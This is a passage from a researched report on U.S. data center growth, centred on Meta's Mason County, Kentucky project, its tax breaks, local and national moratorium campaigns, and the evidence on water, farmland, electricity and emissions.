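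The first phase is a single 396 MW data center. Six data centers of that size would draw nearly 2,400 MW, a little more than the amount in the power application that residents had found. Baxtel's trade listing *Mason County Data Center* gives the site a planned date of 2028, with expansions through 2038.

The tax break works through an industrial revenue bond. The county formally buys Meta's buildings and equipment and leases them back to the company. Kentucky's constitution exempts government property from property tax, so Meta owes none to the county or the school district for 40 years. Each later building would get its own bond and 40-year exemption, so one added in 2038 could be exempt until about 2078.

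Bailey (2026), in *Meta Data Center Receiving Approximately $50 Million a Year in Tax Breaks*, estimates that without the bond Meta would owe about $59 million a year in local property taxes on the first building. Under the deal, it will pay $7.94 per square foot to the county and $3.18 to the schools, or roughly $5 million and $2 million a year. The total is about 12 percent of what it would otherwise owe. Meta also guarantees that the schools will receive at least $10 million a year from a separate tax on the electricity it buys.

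Officials said in 2025 that the company would become the county's largest property taxpayer, WCPO reported, but under the bond it will pay no local property tax. The $17 million a year is still a lot for a county this size, about $1,000 per resident. But the county and schools give up about $52 million a year, more than the $32 million payroll that officials promised. The forgone revenue equals about $130,000 a year for each of the 400 jobs.

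Those figures assume that Meta would have built in Mason County without the tax break. If Meta would have gone elsewhere, the county gave up nothing and gained the payments, along with about $130 million that Meta has promised for water, roads and public safety. Neither calculation includes the cost of cleaning up the site if Meta left after 40 years. WinCity Voices' *Data center plans demand public scrutiny* (2026), an opinion column from nearby Winchester, raises the question of who would do that work.

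Kentucky may add a larger tax break. State law allows a 50-year exemption from sales tax on data center equipment. If equipment makes up 80 percent of a $10 billion first phase, as Bailey assumes, the 6 percent tax on it would be $480 million. Meta would save again whenever it replaced the equipment. A state authority has to approve the exemption first. Governor Andy Beshear said the state would examine data center incentives closely (Czar, 2026, *Beshear says state will closely review tax incentives for Meta data center*).

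### Why one refusal seldom stops a project

Huddleston and Bare owned 534 of the acres that Meta's representatives wanted. Officials had approached owners across 5,000 acres, but the rezoning application needed only 2,080. Owners of more than half the area could have refused and still left enough land, provided that the remaining parcels fit together. At least five of Huddleston's neighbors did refuse. Others signed options, and the company redrew its plan around their land.

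The high offers are a small part of the project's cost. At the average price offered to the two women, all 2,900 acres would cost about $144 million, less than 1.5 percent of the $10 billion first phase. A developer with that budget can afford to outbid any farmer for neighboring land. An owner has real leverage only when the project needs a particular parcel, for example because it contains the only practical route for a road or power line.

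An owner who refuses to sell also can't veto a neighbor's rezoning. Huddleston could speak at the hearings like any other resident, but only the fiscal court could decide. A farming community in Pittsylvania County, Virginia, defeated a proposed 1,000-acre AI facility with help from an environmental law group, Moneywise reports. Residents there fought the project itself, which could work even if some of their neighbors wanted to sell.

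The data center will stand next to the Huddleston farm. McHugh said in October 2025 that he thought the nearest resident would end up three-quarters of a mile (almost 4,000 feet) away. The county's rules require only 750 feet.

Residents of Meadowland Village, a trailer park on the site, had even less choice than the farmers. They told WCPO that the park's owner had sold it for the project and that they had been offered $50,000 buyouts. They expected to have 90 days to leave once the sale became final. Lisa Helphinstine, a resident, said there were no homes to buy unless you bought five acres or more (MacDonald, 2026, *'I'm being ran out of Mason County'*).

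### Selling the right to develop

Mervin Raudabaugh, an 86-year-old farmer outside Harrisburg, Pennsylvania, turned down $15.7 million from data center developers for his 261 acres, or about $60,000 an acre. He then sold the development rights for less than $2 million to the Lancaster Farmland Trust, a nonprofit land conservation group, so that no later owner could accept such an offer, Moneywise reports.

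The usual legal tool for this is a conservation easement, a permanent restriction on what anyone may build on a piece of land. The farmer still owns the farm and can work it, sell it or leave it to his children, but he gives up the right to develop it for anything other than farming. The trust records the easement in the county's land records, so the restriction also binds whoever buys or inherits the farm. If a later owner tries to build a data center there, the trust can go to court to stop it.

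Rezoning the farm for industry wouldn't change this, since the easement is a property right that belongs to the trust. But a court can end an easement in rare circumstances, and a government can still take the land by eminent domain.

A trust typically pays the difference between the land's market value with development rights and its value as farmland only. Raudabaugh received at most an eighth of the developers' offer, but he still has the farm. He told an interviewer that "only the land that's preserved here is going to be here".

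Huddleston's refusal, by contrast, protects her farm only as long as she or her heirs keep turning down offers. An easement would have permanently barred a data center from her land, but one could still have been built on the fields next door unless enough of her neighbors had also sold their development rights.

### How other Kentucky governments responded

Residents petitioned Mason County for a moratorium, according to Baxtel. But county officials had spent two years recruiting the project and had little reason to adopt one. Other Kentucky governments were more willing to adopt moratoriums.

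In Oldham County, near Louisville, the developer had tried to use the permitting process for private utilities, which would have let it build anywhere in the county. The moratorium that officials took up in June 2025 would still have let its application for a second site go forward, an opponent told Louisville Public Media, but local opposition helped stop the project that summer. In a letter to residents in the Ledger Independent, McNeill described Oldham's developer as speculative and Mason's as an "owner operator". That difference may be part of why opposition succeeded in Oldham and failed in Mason. A speculative developer still has to find a customer for its data center, which a local fight makes harder, while Meta planned to use the Mason campus itself.

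Lexington's council unanimously adopted a moratorium on June 9, 2026, after a Dallas company bought a former Lexmark data center there for $29 million. The planning commission recommended stricter permanent rules on July 30, after hours of public comment, as Czar (2026) reported in *Planning Commission recommends tighter restrictions on future data centers in Lexington*. In October the council extended the moratorium to October 31, 2027, according to the City of Lexington's *Data Centers in Lexington* (2026). The extended moratorium runs almost 17 months, longer than Larimer County's.

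Winchester, east of Lexington, also adopted a pause. It applies only within the city, and surrounding Clark County had not acted by late October. A developer looking for hundreds of acres would be more likely to choose the county.

In September 2026, Woodford County, in the horse country west of Lexington, became the first county in Kentucky to ban data center construction permanently, according to *A Kentucky county becomes first in state to permanently ban data center* (Niemeyer, 2026). One reason was the value of its agricultural land. Unlike a family's refusal to sell, the ban also applies to neighbors who would have sold. But a future county government could repeal it, whereas Raudabaugh's easement will bind whoever owns his farm next.

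## Environmental groups call for a national halt

On October 23, 2025, while residents of Mason County were fighting a single project, Food & Water Watch called on Congress to impose a full national moratorium on approving and building large data centers. It was probably the first national organization to do so, according to its *Environmental Group Calls for Nationwide Moratorium on All New Data Centers* (2025).

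By the following June, more than 500 groups had joined the call, and Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez had announced their bill. But several of the largest environmental organizations did not join because they preferred regulating data centers to stopping them.

### The December letter

On December 8, 2025, Food & Water Watch sent Congress a letter signed by more than 230 groups. Greenpeace, Friends of the Earth and Physicians for Social Responsibility were among them, according to Food & Water Watch's *230+ Groups Call for National Moratorium on New Data Centers* (2025). The letter itself, Food & Water Watch's *National Data Center Moratorium Now!* (2025), lists five harms:

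- **Electricity:** if data centers triple in five years, they will use as much power as about 30 million households.
- **Water:** cooling them would take as much water as 18.5 million households use.
- **Climate:** fossil fuels supply 56 percent of data centers' electricity.
- **Power bills:** electricity rates rose 21.3 percent from 2021 to 2024, which the groups blame largely on data centers.
- **Jobs:** an AI executive, whom the letter does not name, predicted that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years.

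Food & Water Watch was not consistent about these claims. In October it had estimated that AI data centers would use 720 billion gallons of cooling water a year by 2028, enough for the indoor needs of 18.5 million households. The letter used the same household figure for the effect of tripling all data centers within five years.

The signers wanted the halt to last "until adequate regulations can be enacted" to protect communities, the environment and health. They did not say what those regulations should contain.

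No member of Congress had endorsed a moratorium at that point. Davidson (2025) reported in *Lawmakers oppose greens’ call for data center moratorium* that even sympathetic Democrats such as Senators Ed Markey and Ron Wyden had not called for one. Davidson also noted that the letter's signers were generally the most progressive green groups. Mitch Jones, Food & Water Watch's managing director of policy and litigation, said groups with direct ties to communities fighting data centers had been much more willing to sign. A moratorium had almost no chance of becoming law under President Trump, but Jones hoped the letter would broaden the conversation in Congress.

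He mentioned Representative Rashida Tlaib of Michigan as a critic of data centers. Tlaib was one of nine cosponsors when Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version of the bill six months later, according to Ocasio-Cortez's House office (*Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026).

### Sanders's endorsement

Sanders endorsed a national moratorium on December 16, eight days after the letter, but for different reasons. He talked about jobs and children's development and did not mention climate, according to *Bernie Sanders endorses data center moratorium* (Davidson, 2025).

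Environmental arguments came later. In February 2026, after Denver's mayor announced a pause, Sanders said in a statement from his Senate office that local officials were right about land, water and electricity costs, then turned to mass job losses and the possibility that AI could escape human control. The environmental groups and Sanders, their main ally in Congress, wanted the same halt, but he was at least as worried about what AI would do as about the data centers themselves.

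### The March report and its demands

On March 4, 2026, seven technology companies signed a pledge at the White House to protect households from higher power bills. Food & Water Watch called the pledge "wholly inadequate" and published a report the same day, according to its *Comprehensive Report Details Case for Nationwide Moratorium on New Data Centers* (2026).

The report, Food & Water Watch's *The Urgent Case Against Data Centers* (2026), adds many harms that the December letter had left out. They include the loss of farmland, noise, diesel fumes from backup generators, electronic waste, tax breaks, and the risk that the public would have to bail out AI companies after a crash. The report ends with five demands:

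- an immediate moratorium at the federal, state and local levels
- rules for data centers that fully protect people and the environment
- rules for AI that cover jobs, the distribution of economic gains, copyright, privacy, children, deepfakes and democracy
- an end to federal and state efforts to override local control
- an end to all public subsidies for AI data centers

The halt would end once both sets of rules were in place, but the report gives no water limit, emissions standard or date for judging whether the rules were good enough.

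Jones went further on March 25, the day Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez announced the bill. In Food & Water Watch's *Sanders/AOC AI Data Center Act is Desperately Needed as Energy Bills Skyrocket* (2026), he endorsed it and said the question was "if – not how" the industry could ever operate safely. If it could not, the pause would become a ban. By contrast, a county pause such as Larimer's has an expiration date, though the commissioners can extend it.

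### Why a halt before rules

Part of the argument is that governments need more time. Jones said the industry had caught political and community leaders "completely off guard". Larimer County's commissioners had paused applications for much the same reason, since their code did not mention data centers.

Food & Water Watch also argues that fixing one harm often makes another worse. Closed-loop cooling saves water but can use more electricity. The group says these systems often lose a quarter of their water every month, which would make "zero water" promises like the one in Mason County misleading. A data center that gets power directly from a neighboring power plant may stop paying for the grid, leaving other customers to cover the cost. The report cites the utility Exelon's estimate that exempting one 480 MW customer in this way would cost households $121 million a year, or about $26 each.

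AI Now Institute's *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers* describes another weakness of local rules as a collective action problem. After a backlash in Memphis, a data center project moved across the state line but still affected the same people's air and water. A new data center can also raise bills across a utility's whole service area, including in towns that had no vote on it.

All of this supports strong national rules, but it supports a halt only if Congress would take a long time to write them or if projects already under construction would escape them. Both seem likely. Counties use moratoriums to prevent a similar escape, by keeping developers from gaining vested rights under the old code. But if Congress is slow, a halt that stays in place until the rules are written could last many years.

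### The June letter and the coalition

On June 11, 2026, more than 520 groups from 48 states signed a new letter (Food & Water Watch, 2026). The text is nearly the same as that of the December letter. The main addition is a paragraph on Tribal Nations, which covers the strain data centers put on tribal lands and AI's misrepresentation of Native languages and history. The signers also updated the figure on power bills to a 31 percent rise in residential electricity prices between 2020 and 2025.

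Common Dreams' *Alarmed by 'Rapid, Largely Unregulated Rise' of AI Data Centers* (2026) pointed out that the letter does not name the Sanders–Ocasio-Cortez bill or any other bill. In the letter, the groups call for a moratorium on all "new data centers", while Food & Water Watch's press release, *500+ Groups from 47 States Call for Nationwide AI Data Center Moratorium* (2026), refers to "new hyperscale data centers". Only the letter's wording would cover a small server facility.

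The total of 520 includes a few duplicates and some small businesses, such as an acupuncture practice in Florida. Nearly 90 signers were from New York and only one was from Idaho. Five were from Kentucky, but We Are Mason County was not among them. Most of the local opposition in Kootenai and Mason counties apparently developed without the national campaign.

The same day, Food & Water Watch and seven other groups launched the Stop Data Centers Coalition to share resources and support local campaigns. The seven are Citizens Action Coalition of Indiana, GreenLatinos, MediaJustice, the North Carolina Environmental Justice Network, Our Revolution, the Pennsylvania chapter of Physicians for Social Responsibility, and Third Act, which organizes older Americans. The coalition's slogan, "No New Data Centers!", seems to call for a ban rather than a pause.

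Yoder (2026) reported in *Climate activists take on a new foe* that the climate movement was finding new energy in local data center fights at a time when climate action had stalled.

Since then the campaign has also opposed bills that would help developers. In June, more than 200 groups asked Congress to reject a package that included the "Ratepayer Protection Act". Jones called the act a handout to the industry in Food & Water Watch's *200+ Groups to Congress*. In October, *185 Groups Slam Permitting Reform’s Sweetheart Deal for Data Centers* (Trotter, 2026) announced a letter against a federal permitting bill. *160+ Groups to Congress* (Gladstone, 2026) announced a November letter that also opposed AI data centers on public lands.

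### Local campaigns in Indiana and North Carolina

Local opposition in Indiana preceded Food & Water Watch's national call in October 2025. White County adopted a moratorium that month, after months of protest against a project there. According to Food & Water Watch's *The New Coalition Taking on Big Tech's AI Data Centers* (2026), Citizens Action Coalition, a statewide consumer and environmental group, has helped communities stop at least a dozen proposed data centers. It also organized 27 groups to ask for a statewide moratorium.

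Only two Indiana groups signed the December letter. By June there were 19, many of them formed around a single city or county, such as No Data Centers Hobart Indiana, Protect Henry County and White County Indiana Against Data Centers. These groups gave the national campaign evidence of local support, and the coalition offered them the resources and membership of national organizations.

The number of North Carolina signers also grew, from eight in December to 25 in June. Food & Water Watch reported that the North Carolina Environmental Justice Network (NCEJN) and its partners had helped pass at least 17 local moratoriums by June. Rania Masri, the network's co-director, put the state's total at "20 and counting" in an NCEJN (2026) statement. She cited these pauses as proof that data centers are not inevitable.

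Emily Wurth, Food & Water Watch's organizing director, said the national groups were following residents' lead. The timing in Indiana fits her account. It is less clear how many local victories depended on national help, since the counts come from the groups themselves.

### Groups that prefer rules

The Sierra Club, the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), Earthjustice and the Environmental Defense Fund did not sign either letter as national organizations. The first three have published what they want instead.

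The Sierra Club released a guide for data center developers in September 2024, a year before Food & Water Watch's call, according to a statement from its Georgia chapter (2026). Its national position is that data centers should pay for all of their electricity, buy the vast majority of it from new renewable sources, and disclose their water and power use. The group would stop individual projects that harm the public "when all else fails". Sierra Club's *Data Centers* cites rate and transparency policies that the group helped win in Oregon, Missouri, Michigan, Nevada and Virginia. The Sierra Club sees these policies as evidence that states can protect customers without a national halt.

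Sierra Club chapters do not all agree on a moratorium. In February 2026, the Michigan chapter (Sierra Club, 2026) called for a temporary halt to all data center development in the state until legislators adopted a comprehensive plan. The New Jersey chapter's article *Legislation Can Protect Us From Data Centers* (Sierra Club, 2026) left open whether to impose a moratorium but asked for rules "fast".

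NRDC sees data centers as an opportunity as well as a threat. Its *The AI Boom Is Stressing the Grid* argues that technology companies need power quickly and can afford to pay for new clean sources, so states could use that demand to speed up the energy transition. It cites a Duke University study that found the grid could absorb 100,000 MW of new data centers without new power plants if the data centers briefly cut or shifted their computing when demand peaked. Jackson Morris, NRDC's director of state power policy, thinks state and local action is more promising than anything happening in Washington.

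Food & Water Watch and NRDC disagree about clean power. Food & Water Watch argues in its report that even a data center with its own new wind or solar farm uses electricity that could have replaced a fossil fuel plant. NRDC argues that many of those sources would not get built without the data center's money. NRDC is right if a lack of buyers is holding clean energy back, but if the limit is land, equipment or grid connections, each data center takes clean power from someone else.

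Earthjustice's *Policymakers are Playing Catch-Up with the AI Data Centers Race* calls for strong, enforceable guardrails but does not endorse a halt. It describes more than 30 federal bills, which range from banning construction to overriding environmental rules.

Some groups object to a moratorium on practical grounds. Hannah Flath of the Illinois Environmental Council told the climate news site Heatmap, for its article *Democrats’ Growing Divide Over Data Centers*, that a moratorium was not "politically feasible" in her state. Her group backs the POWER Act, a bill that would make data centers cleaner. She also said that the growing demand for moratoriums helps because it lets her offer legislators a middle ground.

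The two camps may have similar long-term goals. Ben Dziobek, whose Climate Revolution Action Network in New Jersey signed both letters, has the motto "ban, legislate, regulate". But when Heatmap asked him what should follow a moratorium, he said he wanted technology companies to pay for the clean energy transition, which is close to NRDC's goal.

### Who endorsed the bill

Support for a moratorium is much broader than documented support for the bill. The announcements from both sponsors' offices, including *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) from Bernie Sanders's Senate office, list no endorsing groups. Food & Water Watch explicitly backs the bill, and its page on the new coalition calls passing it "imperative". The group's *Congress* identifies the bill by number and asks supporters to write to their representatives about it. None of the launch statements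 from the coalition's seven other leading groups mentions the bill.

Other groups' positions on the bill are less clear. Noor's *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters* reports that Camden Weber of the Center for Biological Diversity responded to the bill by saying "we've got to hit pause", which supports a pause without quite endorsing this one. The AI Now Institute recommends a "time-bound" federal moratorium and cites the bill as a strong example, although the bill's halt would end with new laws rather than on a set date. In a policy guide discussed in Heatmap's *The Environmental Group That Wants to Stop Data Centers*, the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen urged states and localities to adopt moratoriums. After the November 2026 elections, Free Press Action's *Tell the Incoming Congress* asked for a federal moratorium without naming a bill.

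| Position | Groups | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Endorses the bill | Food & Water Watch | Food & Water Watch |
| Cites the bill as a strong example | AI Now Institute | AI Now Institute |
| Called for a pause in response to the bill | Center for Biological Diversity | Noor |
| National moratorium, no bill named | Greenpeace USA, Friends of the Earth US, Physicians for Social Responsibility, Third Act, GreenLatinos, MediaJustice and about 500 others | Food & Water Watch |
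| National moratorium, no bill named | Free Press Action | Free Press Action |
| State and local moratoriums | Public Citizen | Heatmap |
| Moratorium in Michigan | Sierra Club's Michigan chapter | Sierra Club |
| Rules and clean power conditions | Sierra Club (national) | Sierra Club |
| Rules and clean power conditions | NRDC | NRDC |
| Enforceable guardrails | Earthjustice | Earthjustice |
| State regulation in Illinois | Illinois Environmental Council | Heatmap |

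### Critics and replies

Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington dismissed the December letter and said the groups should push for more renewable energy to meet growing demand. A writer for C3, a publication for conservatives who care about climate, agreed with the groups that data centers need oversight but argued that a sweeping national freeze would replace targeted solutions and discourage investment.

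Food & Water Watch replies that the proposed targeted solutions are too weak. When Pennsylvania Governor Josh Shapiro offered faster permits to data centers that met certain standards, the group called it "a naive effort to placate" opponents. One standard was that data centers get at least a third of their power from clean sources by 2035. Heatmap noted that two years earlier, Shapiro had wanted utilities to get at least half of their power from carbon-free sources by 2035.

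Tre Easton of the Searchlight Institute, a Democratic-leaning think tank, warned that if one state adopts a moratorium, a company like Meta will build in a state with weaker rules. This is a good argument against relying on state pauses, and AI Now uses the same reasoning to argue for a national one.

Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* puts more weight on public information. In Memphis, a community group had to do its own monitoring of pollution from xAI's data center. A pause wouldn't automatically produce that information, but it can give officials time to require it. Logan County adopted its study requirements during a pause.

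Climate groups also have to worry that data center pauses will spread to wind and solar farms. Deanna Noel, Public Citizen's climate campaigns director, told Heatmap that advocates need clear messaging and that policymakers must write moratoriums that don't accidentally halt clean energy. In Logan County, the commissioners deliberately paused wind power and community solar gardens along with data centers.

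## The evidence on water, farmland, climate, power bills and jobs

In 2026, researchers published better figures on most of the issues that opponents and developers dispute. The new figures support opponents' concerns about electricity demand and the strain a large data center can put on a small water system, but not the biggest claims about national water use, lost farmland or past increases in power bills. Developers also often appear to promise too many jobs.

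### How much water a data center uses

Published figures often conflate withdrawal, all the water a facility takes in, with consumption, the part that never returns to the local supply, mostly because it evaporates. *How Much Water Do Data Centers Use?*, a Pacific Institute brief by Cooley and Shimabuku (2026), collects figures on 65 large data centers around the world. The median facility withdrew 121,000 gallons a day, and withdrawals ranged from 270 gallons to 3.9 million gallons a day. A typical facility consumed 74 percent of the water it withdrew, compared with an average of about 12 percent for public water supplies.

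Of the 65 data centers in the sample, 91 percent used more water than the average large office building, which uses 18,000 gallons a day. Industry representatives have argued that most data centers use no more water than a large office building. The sample leans toward very large data centers, so their claim may still be true of small ones.

Companies usually report water efficiency in liters per kilowatt-hour (kWh) of electricity that the computers use. Seven of the world's 20 largest operators don't publish this figure, according to Koomey's *Reviewing fleet average onsite water and infrastructure energy efficiency*, a study Amazon paid for.

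With this measure it is possible to work an example. Computers that draw 100 MW all year use 876 million kWh. At 1.8 liters per kWh, an estimate for AI data centers that Cooley and Shimabuku cite, cooling them would consume about 417 million gallons, or 1,280 acre-feet. (An acre-foot covers one acre to a depth of one foot.)

But 1.8 is a high figure. Evaporating about 1.5 liters of water removes one kWh of heat, so a data center would have to use evaporative cooling nearly all year to reach 1.8. *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) calculated an average of 0.55 for five of the largest technology companies in 2024, using the companies' own reports. At that rate, the total in the example would be 127 million gallons, or 391 acre-feet.

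For 2025, Microsoft reported a water-use rate of 0.27 and Amazon reported 0.12. According to TechRadar's *Amazon reveals exactly how much water its data centers used last year*, Amazon's data leave out partner locations, and Google's rate in 2024 was 1.15.

The last column of this table is based on irrigated alfalfa consuming three acre-feet per acre in a season, a rough figure for the interior West.

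| Rate used for the 100 MW example | Liters per kWh | Million gallons a year | Acre-feet a year | Acres of alfalfa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI data centers, modeled (Cooley and Shimabuku) | 1.8 | 417 | 1,280 | 430 |
| Companies that lease out data center space, 2024 (Han and colleagues) | 0.65 | 150 | 462 | 150 |
| Large technology companies, 2024 (Han and colleagues) | 0.55 | 127 | 391 | 130 |
| All U.S. data centers, modeled for 2023 (Cooley and Shimabuku) | 0.36 | 83 | 256 | 85 |
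| Microsoft, 2025 | 0.27 | 62 | 192 | 64 |
| Amazon, 2025 | 0.12 | 28 | 85 | 28 |

At the 2024 average, a 100 MW data center would consume about as much water as one circular field under a center-pivot sprinkler. Growing irrigated alfalfa on 224 acres, the size of the average data center land deal, would consume more water than running the data center there.

Farms and data centers don't usually draw on the same supply, though. Farms mostly use untreated water from ditches and wells, while 76 percent of the data center water in Cooley and Shimabuku's sample was drinking water. Moving water from one use to the other can also be difficult. A developer in Imperial County, California, reportedly tried to take farmland out of production and transfer its water to a data center, but the irrigation district refused, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Water* (2026).

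### Power plants, closed loops and national totals

Data centers also use water indirectly, because the gas, coal and nuclear plants that supply their electricity consume it. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that U.S. data centers consumed 17 billion gallons on site in 2023 and 12 times as much through their electricity use, according to Latitude Media's *Data centers’ hidden water footprint is linked to the grid*.

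*The Data Center Water Problem Is Soluble* (2026), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, disputes the second number because the laboratory counted hydropower, which consumes far more water than other sources. Without hydropower, ITIF puts the average for thermal power plants at 0.47 gallons per kWh. If such plants supplied all the electricity in the 100 MW example, they would consume about 415 million gallons a year, a little over three times the average on-site use.

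Harvard researchers found a similar ratio when they estimated that 472 large U.S. data centers account for about 300 billion liters (80 billion gallons) of water a year, three-quarters of it from power generation, according to the Salata Institute's *Study maps water footprint of AI data centers* (2026).

A data center can appear to use much more water than it does if an estimate doesn't separate on-site use from use at power plants. The Gardner Policy Institute's *Data Center Growth in Utah and the United States* (2026) compares the water use of a 100 MW data center to that of 6,500 households. The Congressional Research Service explains that this estimate, from the International Energy Agency, includes power plants. On-site use alone equals that of about 2,600 households.

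Closed-loop cooling can cut on-site water use to almost nothing, but the term describes only how heat leaves the computers. The building must still release that heat outdoors, either by dry cooling, which uses fans and chillers, or by evaporating water. Han and colleagues describe an Indiana data center that has a closed loop but has secured 8 million gallons of water a day for evaporative cooling in the hottest weather. Whether Mason County's project can keep its promise of "zero water for cooling" therefore depends on its outdoor equipment.

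Dry cooling uses more electricity. Amazon says chillers use 25 to 35 percent more, often on hot days when the grid is under stress. The difference is smaller over a whole year. In Nevada, one company's mostly dry-cooled data center needed 6 to 10 percent more energy than its evaporative one for the same computing, according to Han and colleagues. In the 100 MW example, that would add roughly 60 to 90 million kWh a year, and thermal plants would consume 30 to 40 million gallons of water to generate it. Dry cooling would still save water overall, since the average data center of that size consumes 127 million gallons on site.

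Food & Water Watch's estimate of 720 billion gallons a year for cooling AI data centers is not credible. The group expected the same data centers to use 300 billion kWh of electricity, which implies about 9 liters per kWh, six times what evaporation requires. Han and colleagues project that all U.S. data centers will withdraw 80 to 150 billion gallons in 2030 if their efficiency does not improve. That would be about 1 percent of withdrawals by public water systems.

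Even official figures can be too high. The Congressional Research Service repeats a water industry estimate that data centers account for about 2 percent of national water consumption. By Han and colleagues' numbers, the 17 billion gallons data centers consumed in 2023 would be only about 1 percent of what public water systems consume. Their share of national consumption would be smaller still, because public water systems don't include most farm irrigation.

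### The strain on a town or an aquifer

A water system needs enough pipes, pumps and treatment capacity for the hottest day of the year, which is also when a data center with evaporative cooling needs the most water. Han and colleagues found that such a data center's water use on its peak day is often six times its daily average and sometimes more than ten times. At a hospital, the ratio is usually below three.

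A 100 MW data center with evaporative cooling needs an estimated 0.5 to 2.5 million gallons of water on a peak day, and more than 5 million in hot climates. A Wisconsin town of 12,000 that was expecting a data center had less than 2 million gallons a day of spare capacity. In Newton County, Georgia, a developer asked for 6 million gallons a day, and a representative of the water authority responded, "we just don't have the water".

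Kootenai County's commissioners assumed water use of 500,000 to 5 million gallons a day when they adopted their pause. That range is too high as a yearly average for most data centers but about right for a peak day at a 100 MW site.

New water capacity takes years to build. The Indiana data center may not run at full capacity until 2031, when its water supply is due to be ready. Developers sometimes pay for the work, and one company committed up to $400 million to local water infrastructure in Louisiana. Nationally, Han and colleagues expect data centers to need 697 to 1,451 million gallons a day of new water capacity through 2030 if efficiency stays the same. For comparison, New York City's whole supply averages about 1,000 million gallons a day. If data centers' water use per unit of computing fell by 10 percent a year, they would need only 227 to 604 million gallons a day of new capacity.

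Permits are a poor guide to actual water use. Meta registered its Louisiana data center to consume more than 23 million gallons a day but says it will average 1.5 million, according to local reporting that the Congressional Research Service cites. Residents could reasonably reach opposite conclusions about the project depending on whether they read the permit or Meta's statement.

The Gardner Policy Institute reports that 43 percent of planned U.S. data centers are in areas of high or extremely high water stress. Nearly all of Utah's are on the Wasatch Front, which has high water stress.

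There is strong evidence that a data center that uses evaporative cooling can overwhelm a small town's water system, but the evidence for a national water crisis is weak. The danger to an aquifer depends on how much water flows into it and how much other users pump out. One average 100 MW data center above the Rathdrum Prairie Aquifer would consume little water compared with the 600,000 people who drink from it, but a cluster of much larger ones could be a serious burden.

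### Farmland

Official statistics don't appear to cover how much farmland data centers have taken, but it is possible to estimate an upper limit. Cooley and Shimabuku report estimates of about 1,500 to nearly 5,000 U.S. data centers. If 5,000 data centers each occupied 224 acres of former farmland, they would cover 1.1 million acres, or 0.13 percent of the roughly 880 million acres of U.S. farmland in 2022. The real share is much smaller, because 87 percent of existing data centers are in urban areas and most need far less than 224 acres.

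The United States lost about 20 million acres of farmland between 2017 and 2022. Almost all of that loss must have had causes other than data centers, such as housing.

Expected growth through 2030 doesn't change this comparison much. The Gardner Policy Institute expects more than 700 new data centers by 2030. At 224 acres each, they would take about 157,000 acres. Even if each were as large as Meta's 2,900-acre site in Mason County, they would take around 2 million acres, a tenth of what the country lost in those five years. These totals exclude land for the power lines, gas plants and solar farms that supply the data centers.

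The local effect can still be large. More than two-thirds of planned data centers are in rural areas, and developers look for big, unbroken blocks of land near power and water, often good farmland. Meta's site alone covers roughly 2 percent of Mason County. Once a company builds on a field, nobody is likely to farm it again.

Some landowners have turned down offers from data center developers of more than $120,000 an acre, according to Farm Policy News, about 20 times the going rate for farmland around Maysville. High offers help farmers who own land and want to retire but hurt those who rent their fields or hope to expand. Karen Dalton, a Republican candidate for Congress in Pennsylvania, said farmers had told her they were struggling to find new land, though data centers are presumably only one reason.

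Data centers can harm farming in a particular county, but they don't threaten the national food supply. The evidence for local harm consists of individual cases, and better evidence would require counting the acres of farmland lost to data centers.

### Electricity demand and climate

The evidence supports the opponents more strongly on electricity. In *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, written for Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026) estimated that data centers used 192 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billion kWh) in 2024, which was 4.7 percent of U.S. electricity. They expect data centers to use 649 TWh in 2030, or 11.8 percent, and to cause a third of all growth in demand over those six years.

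They used sales data to estimate how many servers and AI chips are in operation, multiplied that by the power each draws, and added cooling and other overhead. The result depends heavily on chip sales and how intensively the chips are used, so their full range for 2030 is 521 to 843 TWh. The International Energy Agency used a similar method in early 2025 and expected about 430 TWh.

Food & Water Watch's figure of 300 TWh for AI data centers by 2028 fits these forecasts well. Smith and colleagues expect all data centers, including those not used for AI, to use 464 TWh that year.

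Demand could still fall short. Their model assumes that current trends continue and doesn't account for a shortage of grid power. In April 2026, developers had not broken ground on 60 percent of the capacity they planned to open in 2027, according to Hiatt, in *Data Center Growth*, an August 2026 presentation on the Utah Legislature's website. The growth is also uneven, and many states have no growth in electricity demand, as Koomey (2026) pointed out in *My keynote address for the Ohio Manufacturers' Association*.

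Emissions are harder to estimate. Guidi, Dominici and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers*, matched 403 hyperscale data centers to their regional grids and assumed each used the region's average mix of power. They estimated that fossil fuels supplied 54 percent of the electricity, close to the 56 percent in the environmental groups' December letter, and that the data centers emitted between 37 and 54 million metric tons of carbon dioxide a year.

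Guidi and colleagues also found that the electricity was 48 percent more carbon-intensive than the U.S. average, at 545 grams of carbon dioxide per kWh against 370. This seems inconsistent with their own fuel mix, which was 38 percent gas and 15 percent coal. Gas plants emit a little over 400 grams per kWh and coal plants about 1,000, so that mix should come to somewhat more than 300 grams, below the national average. Total emissions would then be closer to 25 million tons. Depending on which figure is right, these data centers cause roughly 2 to 4 percent of U.S. power plant emissions.

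A data center that runs on its own gas plant gets none of its electricity from cleaner sources. Han and colleagues note that developers increasingly build power plants on site, typically gas-fired, because the grid can't serve them soon enough. Utah had 2,600 MW of data centers under construction in early 2026, of which 1,700 MW was to be powered off the grid or directly by an on-site plant, according to the Gardner Policy Institute. If gas plants supplied all 1,700 MW at full power, they would emit about 6 million tons a year. State regulators can sometimes block such plans. In July, New Mexico regulators rejected a pipeline that would have served a 2,500 MW campus, according to press reports that Hiatt cites.

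The largest technology companies got about 92 percent of their energy from carbon-free sources in 2025, according to an industry report covered by Data Center Post. This is compatible with the 54 percent fossil share because the two figures measure different things. The companies count the clean power they buy under contract, even if the wind farm is far away and produces at other hours, while Guidi and colleagues count what the local grid generates.

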